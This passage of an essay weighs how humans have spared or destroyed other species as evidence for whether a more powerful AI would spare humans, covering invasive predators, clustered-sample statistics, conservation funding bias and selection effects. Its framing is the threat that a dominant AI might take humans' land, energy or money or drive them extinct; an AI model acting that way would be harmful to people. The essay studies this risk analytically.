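*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links 30 invasive predators to the extinction or endangerment of 738 vertebrate species, and to 58% of all extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. According to Deakin University, where Doherty worked, introduced rodents have contributed to 75 extinctions and cats to 63, with dogs and pigs further down the list. Few people would say that rats are more intelligent than dogs, so this ranking does not fit well with the idea that more intelligent species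 "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. According to an article in Noema, people discussing AI often assume this.

These animals are therefore fairly good evidence that a newcomer can do great damage without being especially clever. The damage also depends heavily on the victims. According to The Conversation, native plants and animals in Mauritius had evolved no protection against the macaques that people brought there, because they had never encountered anything like them. Humans have never encountered a superhuman AI either, but unlike those native animals, they can discuss a danger before it arrives.

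But rats and cats reached most of these islands on ships. Humans therefore partly caused the extinctions that followed, and counting them alongside the human case counts some of the same history twice. The number of extinctions these predators caused is also disputed. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, argue that no population studies support the claim for most of the Australian mammals said to be threatened by foxes or cats, and that in many places the records do not confirm that the predators arrived before the mammals disappeared. A reply, *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, finds substantial flaws in their analysis and concludes from several lines of evidence that the two predators contributed to most of the country's mammal extinctions. Both sides agree that people introduced the cats and foxes.

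The mechanism is also different, since few people expect AI to prey on humans. A machine that took land, energy or money from humans would be more like a competitor, and *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species to extinction. Freitas-Groff answers that predation, disease and over-harvesting are all ways in which a species expands without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same. This is a reasonable description of the danger, but it does not justify applying the same extinction rates to AI, because those rates depend heavily on how the newcomer harms its neighbours.

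Much older organisms had still larger effects. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points to cyanobacteria, microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made all later air-breathing life possible. Freitas-Groff mentions that the same microbes may have set off an ice age that covered the planet, and that burrowing worms may have wiped out many of the earliest large organisms. Humans therefore have serious rivals as the living things that have changed the Earth most, and those rivals had no brains or very small ones.

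Klotz also argues that people judge a species' success by standards that suit humans, such as technology and control of the environment. Horseshoe crabs do far better if the standard is how long a lineage lasts, since they have existed for about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This is a good reason not to treat intelligence as the high point of evolution, but it bears only indirectly on AI. The second species argument is about power, and horseshoe crabs have survived this long without gaining power over other species.

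Microbes and rats can't show how dominant agents choose to treat others, because they can't make that choice. A rat on an island cannot decide to leave the last few nests alone, and cyanobacteria could not decide to spare other microbes. Counting them as dominant agents that showed no mercy would push the estimated share of merciful agents towards zero, but only because the sample included things incapable of mercy. The sample has to consist of agents that can notice what they are doing to others and act differently, and humans may still be its only member.

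### Counting societies, periods and people

Humans differ in what they notice and how they act. There are about 200 countries, thousands of recorded cultures and more than eight billion people. If each country, culture or person were a separate case, we would no longer have the problem of generalizing from a single case.

Medical researchers face a similar temptation when they survey many patients at a few clinics. Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so a second patient adds less information than the first. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case: if everyone at a clinic were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one of them. For a group of n equally similar members, the number of independent cases they are worth is:

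effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between members of the same group. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of total variation that comes from differences between groups. If r is 0, groups make no difference and every member counts as a separate case, while if r is 1, all members of a group are the same and together count as one case.

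For 200 human societies with a correlation of 0.9, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 199 × 0.9, or 180.1. Dividing 200 by 180.1 gives about 1.1 independent cases. More societies would not help, because as n grows the result approaches 1/r and then stops:

| Correlation (r) | 10 societies | 200 societies | Unlimited societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
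| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation can be as high as 0.9 even though human societies differ a lot, because it depends on how large those differences are compared with the differences between humans and other kinds of dominant agent. Suppose someone could score every society from 0 to 100 on how well it treats weaker species. Suppose also that human societies' scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points around the human average, while the averages for different kinds of agent have a standard deviation of about 30 points around the average for all kinds. The variance is then about 100 within kinds and 900 between them, so r is about 900/1,000, or 0.9.

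With those figures, someone who estimated the average for all dominant agents from a study of one human society would typically be wrong by about 32 points. Someone who studied 200 societies would typically be wrong by 30, because they would know the human average almost exactly but almost nothing about how far other kinds of agent are from it.

The 30 points are invented, and no study of humans could replace them with a real figure, because estimating how much kinds of agent differ requires at least two kinds. A theoretical argument that minds capable of dominance must all be rather similar would imply that r is low and that human societies count as several cases, but the number of societies would add nothing to that argument. Human societies share a great deal that another kind of agent might lack, including brains with the same evolutionary history and childhoods spent depending on other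 people.

Human societies provide less evidence than their number suggests, even about humans. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who observed that customs with a common source are copies of one original, as *Parasites and politics* recounts. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but share customs inherited from the same Polynesian population. Geographic closeness or shared ancestry explains over half of the variation between nations on many measures of wealth and values.

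Ignoring this can produce false positives. When Claessens and colleagues simulated countries that strongly resembled their neighbours, standard methods found nonexistent relationships up to 77% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating each region with a shared history as one case, but according to *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*, this leaves only six to ten data points.

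Differences between societies can still show what makes humans treat animals well or badly. Aboriginal Australians brought the dingo to Australia at least 3,500 years ago. In the last two centuries, Australians have run programmes to exterminate it because it preys on livestock, as *Gut Microbiota Diversity and Human Diseases* mentions in a passage on the loss of predators. Most Indian states ban the slaughter of cows, while farmers in many other countries raise cattle for beef.

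The dingo's history suggests that people become less tolerant of a predator when they own animals it eats, and researchers could test this in other countries with wolves or lions. The treatment of cows suggests that religion can protect an animal that people would otherwise find useful to kill. Both patterns help predict what another human society will do, but we can't extend them to an artificial agent without some reason to think it would have something like livestock to protect or something like a religion.

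Comparing periods is more useful for the question of control. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and, as Klotz notes, took roughly 290,000 years to develop agriculture. The loss of the megafauna also happened mostly within the last 40,000 years. For most of the species' history, people with brains about as large as ours did not dominate the Earth. This supports the view that dominance came from culture as well as from individual brains. Counting gorillas could not provide this evidence about the cause of dominance, although the evidence still comes from one species.

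Individual people are the worst choice of separate cases, at least when the question is about control. Carlsmith suggests that a human with no education and no help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. The relevant kind of power over other species is one that no single person has ever gained and that eight billion people hold together, with tools most of them could not make. Their separate decisions about pets and meat are decisions about how to use that shared power.

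## Which species do humans spare?

People have rarely used this shared power according to a plan. They cleared land, fished, and carried goods and animals around the world, and many species declined or died out as a result. Much less often, people decided that a particular species should survive or disappear, and paid to make that happen.

### Recorded losses

The main record of losses is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Its assessors sort species into categories that run from Least Concern and Near Threatened to Extinct. Species rated Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered count as threatened. In December 2026 the list covered 180,090 species, and 50,633 of them (28%) were threatened, according to Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*.

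Far fewer species are recorded as extinct. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) gives a total of 873 since 1500. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) gives 951 as of July 2026, but that figure appears to include 83 species that survive only in captivity or cultivation. Little of the increase reflects new losses. The July update moved 15 animals into the Extinct category, and most of the newly listed species disappeared decades ago, according to the website Artensterben.

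The 951 species are only about 0.5% of those on the list at the time, but this figure is a minimum because assessors can record an extinction only if somebody described the species and later looked for it, and nobody has assessed most invertebrates. In IUCN's first full assessment of freshwater clams, mussels and snails, about 4% of the 5,586 species were already extinct, ten times the share among other freshwater animals. Those roughly 220 species are equal to almost a quarter of the July total for all plants and animals.

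A species also counts as surviving until its last member dies. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, fell to about 300 animals after introduced cats and foxes spread through its habitat. It has since recovered to between 2,000 and 3,000, and in July 2026 IUCN moved it from Endangered to Near Threatened. It still occupies only 0.04% of its historical range.

Large animals suffered much heavier losses than small ones in prehistory, but researchers dispute how many of the megafauna extinctions humans caused. The argument for blaming humans is mostly about timing. Large animals disappeared from Australia tens of thousands of years earlier than from the Americas, in both cases after people arrived. Many of these lineages had survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. In New Zealand, all species of moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within a few centuries of the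 first human settlement, when the climate was fairly stable.

Researchers who put more weight on climate point to North America. People were spreading there around the time the last ice age ended, when abrupt warming and cooling changed the vegetation that large herbivores ate. Archaeologists have found places where people killed mammoths and mastodons, but hardly any such sites for most of the other animals that vanished. The scarcity of these sites is limited evidence against hunting as the cause, because a slow-breeding species can die out even if hunters kill only slightly more each year than it can replace. The two causes may also have worked together. The pattern across continents and islands is hard to explain without people, but the share of large animals that died out is an upper limit on the share that humans wiped out.

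### What protection has achieved

To count the species that people have saved, researchers must estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted. In 2021 Friederike Bolam and colleagues asked experts on the most endangered birds and mammals to make this estimate. They concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993. About 15 bird and mammal species definitely or probably died out over the same period, so without conservation the number would have been roughly three to four times as high. People who work on a species may overrate what their work achieved, but even the lowest estimate of prevented extinctions is almost twice the number that occurred.

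In a 2024 meta-analysis in Science, Penny Langhammer and colleagues combined 186 studies that compared conservation with doing nothing. They found that in about two thirds of cases, conservation either improved the state of biodiversity or slowed its decline. The success rate of conservation as a whole may be lower, because researchers evaluate only some projects, and perhaps the promising ones more often.

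The number of sei whales has roughly tripled since the 1970s, and there are now more than 1,200 mature Arabian oryx, a species that had died out in the wild, as Nitnaware reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. To save the whales, people mostly had to stop killing them. The California condor needed much more help. Fewer than 30 remained in the wild in 1982, and conservationists used them to start a captive breeding programme. *Conservation of parasites* (Lymbery and Smit, 2023) reports that more than 300 condors now live in the wild and about 200 in captivity, and that the recovery cost some $115 million over 35 years. That is roughly $230,000 for each living condor.

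*Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* covers 67,217 species in the animal groups that IUCN has assessed comprehensively. About 52% of them, and 59% of the threatened ones, had at least one documented conservation action in place. Critically Endangered species were less likely to have one than Near Threatened species, and 1,324 Critically Endangered species had none documented.

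### Who gets the money

Spending on a species is a better guide to how much people will give up for it than a list of actions is. Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, examined the spending of LIFE, the European Union's main funding programme for the environment. In its database, they found 835 projects between 1992 and 2018 that aimed to conserve particular animal species, excluding those that protected ecosystems in general. If a project covered several species, they divided its budget equally among them.

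Vertebrates received over six times as much money as invertebrates, and birds and mammals alone received at least 70% of the total. But Europe has far more invertebrate species than vertebrate ones, so the gap per known species is much wider, at 468 to 1:

| | Vertebrates | Invertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| LIFE money, 1992–2018 | about €970 million | about €150 million |
| Known species in Europe | about 1,800 | about 130,300 |
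| Species with a LIFE project | 410 (23%) | 78 (0.06%) |
| Money per known species | about €539,000 | about €1,150 |
| Money per species with a project | about €2.4 million | about €1.9 million |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows that an invertebrate species with a project received, on average, about four fifths as much as a vertebrate species with one, though a few expensive projects for the freshwater pearl mussel raise the invertebrate average. Europeans spend a lot on the invertebrates they decide to help, so the gap comes almost entirely from how rarely they choose one.

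Mammola and colleagues then tested whether a species' Red List category, body size or online popularity could explain how many projects it had. They measured popularity by the average monthly volume of Google searches from 2010 to 2019. Their statistical model allowed for the fact that closely related species tend to be alike. Only popularity had a significant relationship with the number of projects, and most projects were for species in the two Red List categories with the lowest extinction risk.

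Extinction risk had no visible effect on funding, which is striking for a conservation programme, but there are several possible explanations. The analysis compared only species that LIFE had already chosen to fund, so it could miss an effect of risk on that choice. For example, an obscure beetle may have to be in serious danger before anyone proposes a project for it, while a bear does not. A species such as the wolf or bear can also be safe worldwide but close to disappearing from one country. A project to save that local population would count as money for a species that is not at risk. Finally, people sometimes protect a widespread animal in the hope of protecting everything else in its habitat, although Mammola and colleagues note that this has had mixed results.

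The link between popularity and funding also has more than one possible explanation. Many of the projects began before 2010, and a project that brings lynx back to a region makes news, so the funding may have caused some of the searches. Popular species also tend to be large, so part of the apparent effect of popularity may be due to size. The study is good evidence that danger does not determine where the money goes, but weaker evidence that popularity does.

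Global conservation funding follows a similar pattern. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, analysed about 14,600 conservation projects spanning 25 years. The projects came from 37 governments and non-governmental organisations and cost $1.93 billion in total, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion’s Share?* (2025). This averages about $77 million a year worldwide. The condor programme costs $5 million a year, equal to about a fifteenth of that.

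Butler Nature's *The bias in saving nature* (2025) reports that vertebrates received 83% of the conservation funding it covers. Plants and insects received about 6% each, and fungi and algae almost nothing. Only about 6% of threatened species received any funding, while 29% of the money went to species classed as Least Concern.

Funders were just as selective among vertebrates. The seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened. Amphibians received 2.5% of recent funding, although they are the most threatened major group of land vertebrates. 41% of amphibian species are threatened, compared with 25% of mammals and 21% of reptiles, according to *Exploring gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation*. About 11% of bird species are threatened (1,256 of 11,185),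 according to Down To Earth's *SOE 2026 extinction tracker*.

The attention turtles received may have helped them. The world's green turtle population is rebounding because of conservation, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). If funding helps species recover, its distribution matters more, because the neglected lizards might have recovered with it too.

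These figures leave out some of the protection that species receive. A national park also shelters frogs and beetles that no project names, which partly explains why 59% of threatened animals in the well-studied groups have some recorded protection while only 6% of threatened species have a funded project. Some funders also have rules that favor species at greater risk. *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN* notes, for instance, that the Mohamed bin Zayed Species Conservation Fund gives priority to Endangered and Critically Endangered species. People can therefore choose by need when they set themselves a rule, although the global totals suggest that such rules are uncommon or cover little of the money.

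Scientists also prefer some species to others. *Too threatened to try*, an analysis of research on rays and skates, finds that the most threatened species are studied the least. One of these was the Java stingaree, a small, plain, disc-shaped ray that lived in shallow water off a poor region. Scientists first described it in 1864 and studied it very little after that. It became the first marine fish known to have been driven extinct by humans.

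### What makes an animal charismatic

Conservationists use the term *charismatic species* for species that attract unusual public affection, most often large mammals. Courchamp, Jaric and colleagues (2018) combined four sources in *The paradoxical extinction of the most charismatic animals* to find out which animals the Western public likes most. They surveyed 4,522 people online and 224 primary schoolchildren in France, Spain and England. They also recorded which animals appeared on the websites of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities and on the covers of animated films by Disney and Pixar, assuming that zoos and film studios know what appeals to people.

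The tiger ranked first, followed by the lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, panda, cheetah, polar bear, grey wolf and gorilla. All ten are large mammals. *Ethics and Care* (Mather, 2019) reports that a similar study produced a list of 20 animals, of which 19 were large, 18 were mammals and 17 were land animals.

Body size is a good proxy for popularity among vertebrates generally, according to a review that combined nine studies of more than 13,000 species, cited by Nguyen, Malina and colleagues (2023) in *WASP*. Birds are a partial exception. Australians who were shown various combinations of traits preferred small, colourful birds with melodious songs. But when asked to name the most attractive birds, the same people tended to name large ones that are prominent in Australian culture.

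The two answers differ because a survey can ask people what they find attractive, while a list of names also depends on which animals they have heard of. Web searches likewise favour species that organisations already promote, so the popularity measure in the LIFE study partly reflects earlier publicity. Past attention can therefore bring a species more attention, and the training of conservationists may contribute to this. Stahl, Lepczyk and Christoffel found in *Evaluating conservation biology texts for bias in biodiversity representation* (2020) that mammals made up 31% of the examples in seven conservation biology textbooks, and that amphibians appeared less than any other main group.

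Similarity to humans also matters, but it is hard to separate from size because so many of the favourites are large mammals. Mather argues that people empathise with animals whose movements and facial expressions resemble their own. Fish have no expressive faces, and most people never see them alive in the wild. Australians asked which animals they would save on an imaginary ark mostly chose mammals and other animals similar to humans. They could choose only from mammals, birds and reptiles, so the study could not show whether they cared about other animals, such as crabs.

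People most commonly feel fear and disgust towards invertebrates. In one study, children liked butterflies most and earwigs least among the arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans). This may help to explain why the giant earwig died out almost unnoticed. Some dislike of animals is learned. Slovenian children felt strong disgust for toads even though most had hardly ever met one, and children's fear of snakes varies between countries. The animals people favour could therefore change, as arguably happened with whales, which many countries once valued mainly for their oil and meat.

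### Popular animals in danger

Affection has not kept people's favourite animals safe. Courchamp and colleagues' ten animals comprise 13 species (including three elephants and two gorillas), and in 2018 all except the grey wolf were threatened. African lion numbers had fallen by 54% in three decades, and Grauer's gorilla numbers by 77% in less than 20 years. Tigers were at less than 7% of their historical numbers. Direct killing by people was one of the main causes.

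Courchamp and colleagues asked 96 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether each of ten well-loved animals was threatened, and on average about half the answers were wrong. The students did better on pandas, tigers and polar bears. Since many people don't know whether the ten animals are endangered, that is unlikely to be why they love them.

Courchamp and colleagues suggest that people judge how common an animal is by its "virtual population", the pictures, toys and logos they see every day. Almost half of the soft toys on Amazon's US site, excluding teddy bears, were one of the ten animals. When 42 volunteers in France noted every image they came across for a week, they saw an average of 4.4 lions a day. Over a year, that adds up to two or three times the number of wild lions in West Africa. On this account, the images harm the real animals by making help seem unnecessary.

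The idea is plausible, but Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate the causal link. Pandas and polar bears are everywhere in toys and advertising, yet most people know they are in trouble, so the images mislead only when nobody publicises the danger. There is also a simpler explanation for why the favourites are at risk. Many of the traits that make an animal like the tiger attractive in a film also make it hard to live near. Large animals need a lot of land and breed slowly, and some kill livestock or people.

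Popularity also cannot remove a threat that comes from the economy as a whole. People who would never deliberately harm a penguin still burn fuel that melts Antarctic sea ice. In April 2026 IUCN moved the emperor penguin to the Endangered category. Changes in sea ice are likely to halve its population by the 2080s, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026).

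Popularity sometimes harms a species directly. The desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa became famous online for its peculiar call, and more people wanted it as a pet. Diamond mining and energy projects are the main causes of its decline, but the pet trade could contribute to a population loss of about 20% in ten years. Mather mentions that after the film *Finding Nemo*, which is about a captured anemone fish, people caught many anemone fish for home aquariums.

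Charismatic species would probably be worse off if nobody cared about them. Panda numbers are increasing, and Mammola and colleagues point to the return of several large carnivores in Europe after steady funding from the EU's LIFE programme. Affection seems to improve a species' chance of getting help, but the help is often too small to outweigh the harm people do to it for other reasons.

### Species people try to eliminate

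In contrast, people put money and effort into removing a few species. Condors carried a louse that lived on no other species. Its extinction was apparently deliberate, since conservationists in the condor programme are believed to have killed the lice when they set up the captive colony. Lymbery and Smit count one species saved and one lost, and mention two to four other species of lice that died out because of efforts to save their hosts.

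Lymbery and Smit argue that if species have value in themselves, parasites have as much as condors. But they accept that human health comes first, and a global plan for conserving parasites excludes those that threaten people's health or livelihoods. Hardly anyone argues for conserving a parasite when human lives are at stake. Guinea worm, which grows inside the body and emerges through the skin, infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s. After a long international campaign to eradicate it, there were 15 human cases in 2024.

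The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals and occasionally people. Governments fight it by breeding the flies in factories, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them in huge numbers. A wild female normally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring. By 2006 this method had cleared the fly from North and Central America as far south as Panama. The fly began to spread north again in 2023, reached Mexico in 2024, and by September 2025 was within 70 miles of Texas. The United States responded by planning a new sterile-fly factory in Texas.

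That campaign has aimed to keep the fly out of a region, and the species remains common in South America. Genetic methods could eliminate an entire species. A *gene drive* is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used one to make females of the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* infertile, and the caged populations collapsed within 11 generations. This species is one of the main carriers of malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

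Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild by the end of 2025. In August of that year, the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, the best-known project working towards such a release, to stop its work in the country. In Science in 2025, Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues concluded that eradicating a species with a gene drive might be acceptable, but only in extremely rare cases. The cases they considered included the screwworm and the malaria mosquito. Of the roughly 3,500 species of mosquito, Target Malaria was working on the few that spread malaria in Africa. Most of the others do people little harm, and nobody is trying to wipe them out or spending much to save them.

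## How does the choice of spared species skew the evidence?

As with those harmless mosquitoes, people neither protect most species nor try to get rid of them, and such species hardly ever come up in arguments about AI. People who expect a powerful machine to be merciful mention pandas and gorillas, while people who expect the opposite mention the dodo. Both groups generalise from a small and unusual sample of what humans have done. Several selection effects shape that sample, and they do not all bias it in the same direction.

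### Survival

People can protect only species that still exist. Conservation biologists use the term *extinction filter* for the way human pressure removes the most vulnerable species early and leaves the ones that cope best. The idea goes back at least to Balmford's *Extinction filters and current resilience* (1996). *Long-term archives reveal shifting extinction selectivity in China's postglacial mammal fauna* (Turvey, Crees and colleagues, 2017) tracks 34 mammal species in China over the last 11,700 years, using more than 250 archaeological and fossil sites and over 4,400 historical records. Plant-eaters suffered more of the earlier losses, while carnivores survived better until recently. A biologist who studied only the animals alive today could misjudge which kinds are vulnerable to people.

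The filter can also make people seem to be growing kinder when their behaviour has not changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that settlers reach a group of islands with 1,000 species. In each century, the 300 fragile species each have a 90% chance of dying out, and the 700 hardy ones each have a 1% chance. About 28% of the species disappear in the first century, 5% of the remainder in the second and 1% in the third. The islanders behave the same way throughout, and the losses slow only because few fragile species are left. Someone who visited in the third century might still conclude that the islanders had learned to live with nature.

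Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, report that bird extinctions typically came soon after people reached an island and then slowed, because the vulnerable species were gone. Fossils of sea animals show a similar effect without human influence, as genera that had existed longer were more likely to survive the next extinction event. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, reproduced this pattern with a model in which survival depends on luck and on each genus's fixed toughness. Letting toughness grow over time did not improve the fit. In the best-fitting version, bad luck caused more than half of the extinctions, so survival is only a rough sign of toughness.

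Living animals and plants show traces of past filtering too. *Extinction filters mediate the global effects of habitat fragmentation on animals* (2019) covers 4,489 species. The share that do badly in broken-up forest was nearly three times as high in regions with little past disturbance as in regions with a lot, though disturbance included fires, glaciers and hurricanes as well as deforestation. Merrien, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *The diversity of resilience patterns of natural populations decreases*, compared 956 wild populations and found less variety in their responses to disturbance where human activity is intense. Filtering would produce this pattern, but so could adaptation to people.

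Past extinctions caused by humans probably helped determine which animals are left for people to like. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* counts 177 large mammals that died out worldwide or on whole continents between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62 and Africa only 18. Six of the ten favourites in Courchamp's survey (the lion, elephant, giraffe, leopard, cheetah and gorilla) live in sub-Saharan Africa, where losses were unusually light. One common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside early humans and had time to adapt to them. If so, lions survived partly because they were good at living near people, and anyone who credits their survival to human restraint will overestimate that restraint.

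### Attention

Famous rescues distract from extinctions that nobody recorded. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about 1,430 bird species have died out in the last 126,000 years, nearly all with some human contribution, and that 788 of them, more than half, left no record that anyone has found. They modelled how the number of known fossil extinctions on 69 groups of islands depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked, then estimated how many would be known if every group had been searched as thoroughly as New Zealand. The result depends on the model, but its assumptions are cautious. For example, it counts no undiscovered extinctions on continents.

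The record is even thinner for less popular animals and poorer places. *Scientific research on animal biodiversity is systematically biased towards vertebrates* found that countries with larger economies produce more studies and very little of the research took place in African countries. *The diversity of ignorance and the ignorance of diversity* describes "dark extinctions", the losses of species that science never knew. A beetle species that disappears from a forest nobody has surveyed is an example.

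Famous extinctions have the opposite effect, because they make unusual losses look typical. The dodo, for example, was the only member of its genus and lived on a single island. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) found that 102 of the 22,760 genera with at least one species assessed by IUCN have died out since 1500, or 0.45%. About three quarters of the extinct genera lived only on islands, and more than half were birds or mammals. The loss was 1.6% for both groups but only 0.16% for assessed insect genera, so using the bird and mammal rate for insects would overstate their losses tenfold. The insect figure is uncertain because assessors have examined only a small fraction of insects, but fish and amphibians are much better covered and have lost less than 0.2% of their genera.

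Anyone who thinks mainly of the dodo will overestimate how often humans wipe out other species. But a lower estimate wouldn't show that humans are more merciful, since most surviving insects persist without human protection because people haven't destroyed what they need.

### Period and wealth

Yellowstone, often described as the first national park, dates from 1872. If organised conservation began around then, it has existed for about 0.05% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) note in *High and Far* that protected areas covered about an eighth of the Earth's land by then, and that governments created most of them during the twentieth century. Examples of protection therefore come overwhelmingly from a few recent generations. Measured by spending, they also come mostly from rich countries. Sawahel reports that upper-income countries accounted for 94% of the conservation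 spending that researchers analysed for 2001 to 2008.

Money is only part of what people give up for wildlife. *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna* (Lindsey, Chapron and colleagues, 2017) scored 152 countries on the range of their large animals, the share of that range under strict protection, and conservation spending as a share of national income. The richest countries spent a disproportionately large share. Yet the countries with above-average overall scores had a lower mean income, about $15,600 per person against $24,100 for the rest. Botswana scored highest, followed by Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe. The index multiplies these components, so a country can raise its score by spending more, but one with few large animals left starts at a disadvantage. That seems reasonable, since people in Denmark, one of the top five countries for spending, can fund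 elephant conservation without living alongside elephants.

Treating the last century as typical makes humans look more merciful than they have been for most of their history. This may not be a mistake when predicting AI, because a machine more capable than people might also be far richer, and a rich society might then be a better guide than a band of hunters. But that assumes wealth leads to mercy, and the same wealth also paid for factory farms. The recent fall in extinctions isn't clear evidence of mercy either. Wiens and Saban found that losses of genera peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s, and the decline since then could reflect better protection, a shortage of fragile island species, or both. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* reports that invasive species on islands caused most past extinctions, whereas the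 main threat now is habitat destruction. Past rates are therefore a poor guide to whether future rates will be higher or lower.

### Cost

Governments tend to protect land of little economic value. Joppa and Pfaff examined protected areas in 147 countries and found that most national networks are biased towards high, steep places far from roads and cities. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* reports that protected and conserved areas cover 17.2% of land, still mostly land of lower economic value. Conservationists call a reserve "residual" if it does little to displace harmful activity. According to *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, governments can end up with such reserves when they try to avoid economic conflict or to meet targets for total area quickly.

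Governments could have protected many more species without spending more. *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* examined the growth of protected areas from 2004 to 2014, which brought 85 threatened vertebrate species under protection for the first time. If governments had chosen sites to cover such species, they could have added 3,086 with the same area, or 2,553 at the same cost. Governments did avoid conflict with farming, but low cost explains only part of their choice of sites.

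A map of reserves therefore exaggerates how much people will sacrifice for other species. It is still evidence of what people do when sparing a species takes little sacrifice. Whether those are the right cases to study depends on how much an AI would have to give up to spare humans, and we can't learn that from a survey of national parks.

### A worked example

Such errors are easy to underestimate. As a made-up example, suppose a world has 10,000 species, of which 1% are charismatic. People protect 90% of the charismatic species and 5% of the rest. That is 90 charismatic species and 495 others, so the true protection rate is 585 out of 10,000, or about 6%.

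Now suppose someone draws half of their examples from the charismatic species and half from the rest. Their estimate will be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 48%, which is eight times too high. Much milder favouritism also does harm:

| Charismatic share of the examples | Estimated rate of protection |
|---|---|
| 1% (the true share) | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 81.5% |

Collecting 10,000 examples in the same way, instead of ten, would only make the person more certain of the wrong answer. The remedy is to estimate the rate separately for each group and weight the groups by their true sizes. People who cite pandas as evidence rarely do this, and they could not do it exactly because nobody knows how many species there are.

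Pessimists can make the same error. Suppose 1% of species have died out. Someone who takes half of their examples from a museum of extinct animals and the other half at random from all species will conclude that about 50% have died out.

The error doesn't affect the claim that humans protect *some* weaker species, which is true at either 6% or 48%. Humans also remain one positive case in the earlier Bayesian calculations, which counted any protection that required a sacrifice as sparing. The error does matter when estimating the chance that a dominant agent will spare a *particular* weaker species, such as humans facing an AI.

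### Species, individuals or biomass

The answer also depends on what one counts. Imagine an island with ten species of wild mammal and a million animals weighing 20 kilograms each on average. People arrive, clear most of the land and bring in 200,000 cattle of 500 kilograms each. One wild species dies out, and the other nine shrink to 100,000 animals, mostly small ones averaging 10 kilograms. These figures are again invented:

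| What is counted | Before people | After people | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild mammal species | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Individual wild mammals | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Biomass of wild mammals | 20,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 5% |
| Biomass of wild mammals and cattle | 20,000 tonnes | 101,000 tonnes | 505% |

The islanders spared nine in ten species, but they eliminated nine in ten wild animals and increased the mass of mammals on the island fivefold. Someone who chooses whether to measure species, animals or mass after seeing the results can support almost any view.

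Real animals raise the same difficulty. The tiger counts as one surviving species, even though more than 93% of tigers are gone. Courchamp and colleagues list nine subspecies, of which three (the Bali, Javan and Caspian tigers) are extinct and a fourth may be. Measuring range gives a different result again. Pandas occupy less than 1% of their former range, while most of the 34 Chinese mammals that Turvey and colleagues studied still occupy more than half of theirs. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of mammal biomass, humans about 36% and wild mammals about 4%.

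Saving a species can also mean killing many individuals. In 2019 Florida's wildlife commission urged homeowners to kill green iguanas, a Central American species that damages gardens and sea walls. It was also concerned that the iguanas might threaten native tree snails. In *Don't Demean "Invasives"*, Abbate and Fischer (2019) object that conservationists apply a double standard when they decide which animals live, and that calling a species "invasive" demeans its members. They accept that killing some animals may be justified, provided that conservationists "kill equally". A count of species would record the benefit to the snails but not the dead iguanas, which a count of individuals would include.

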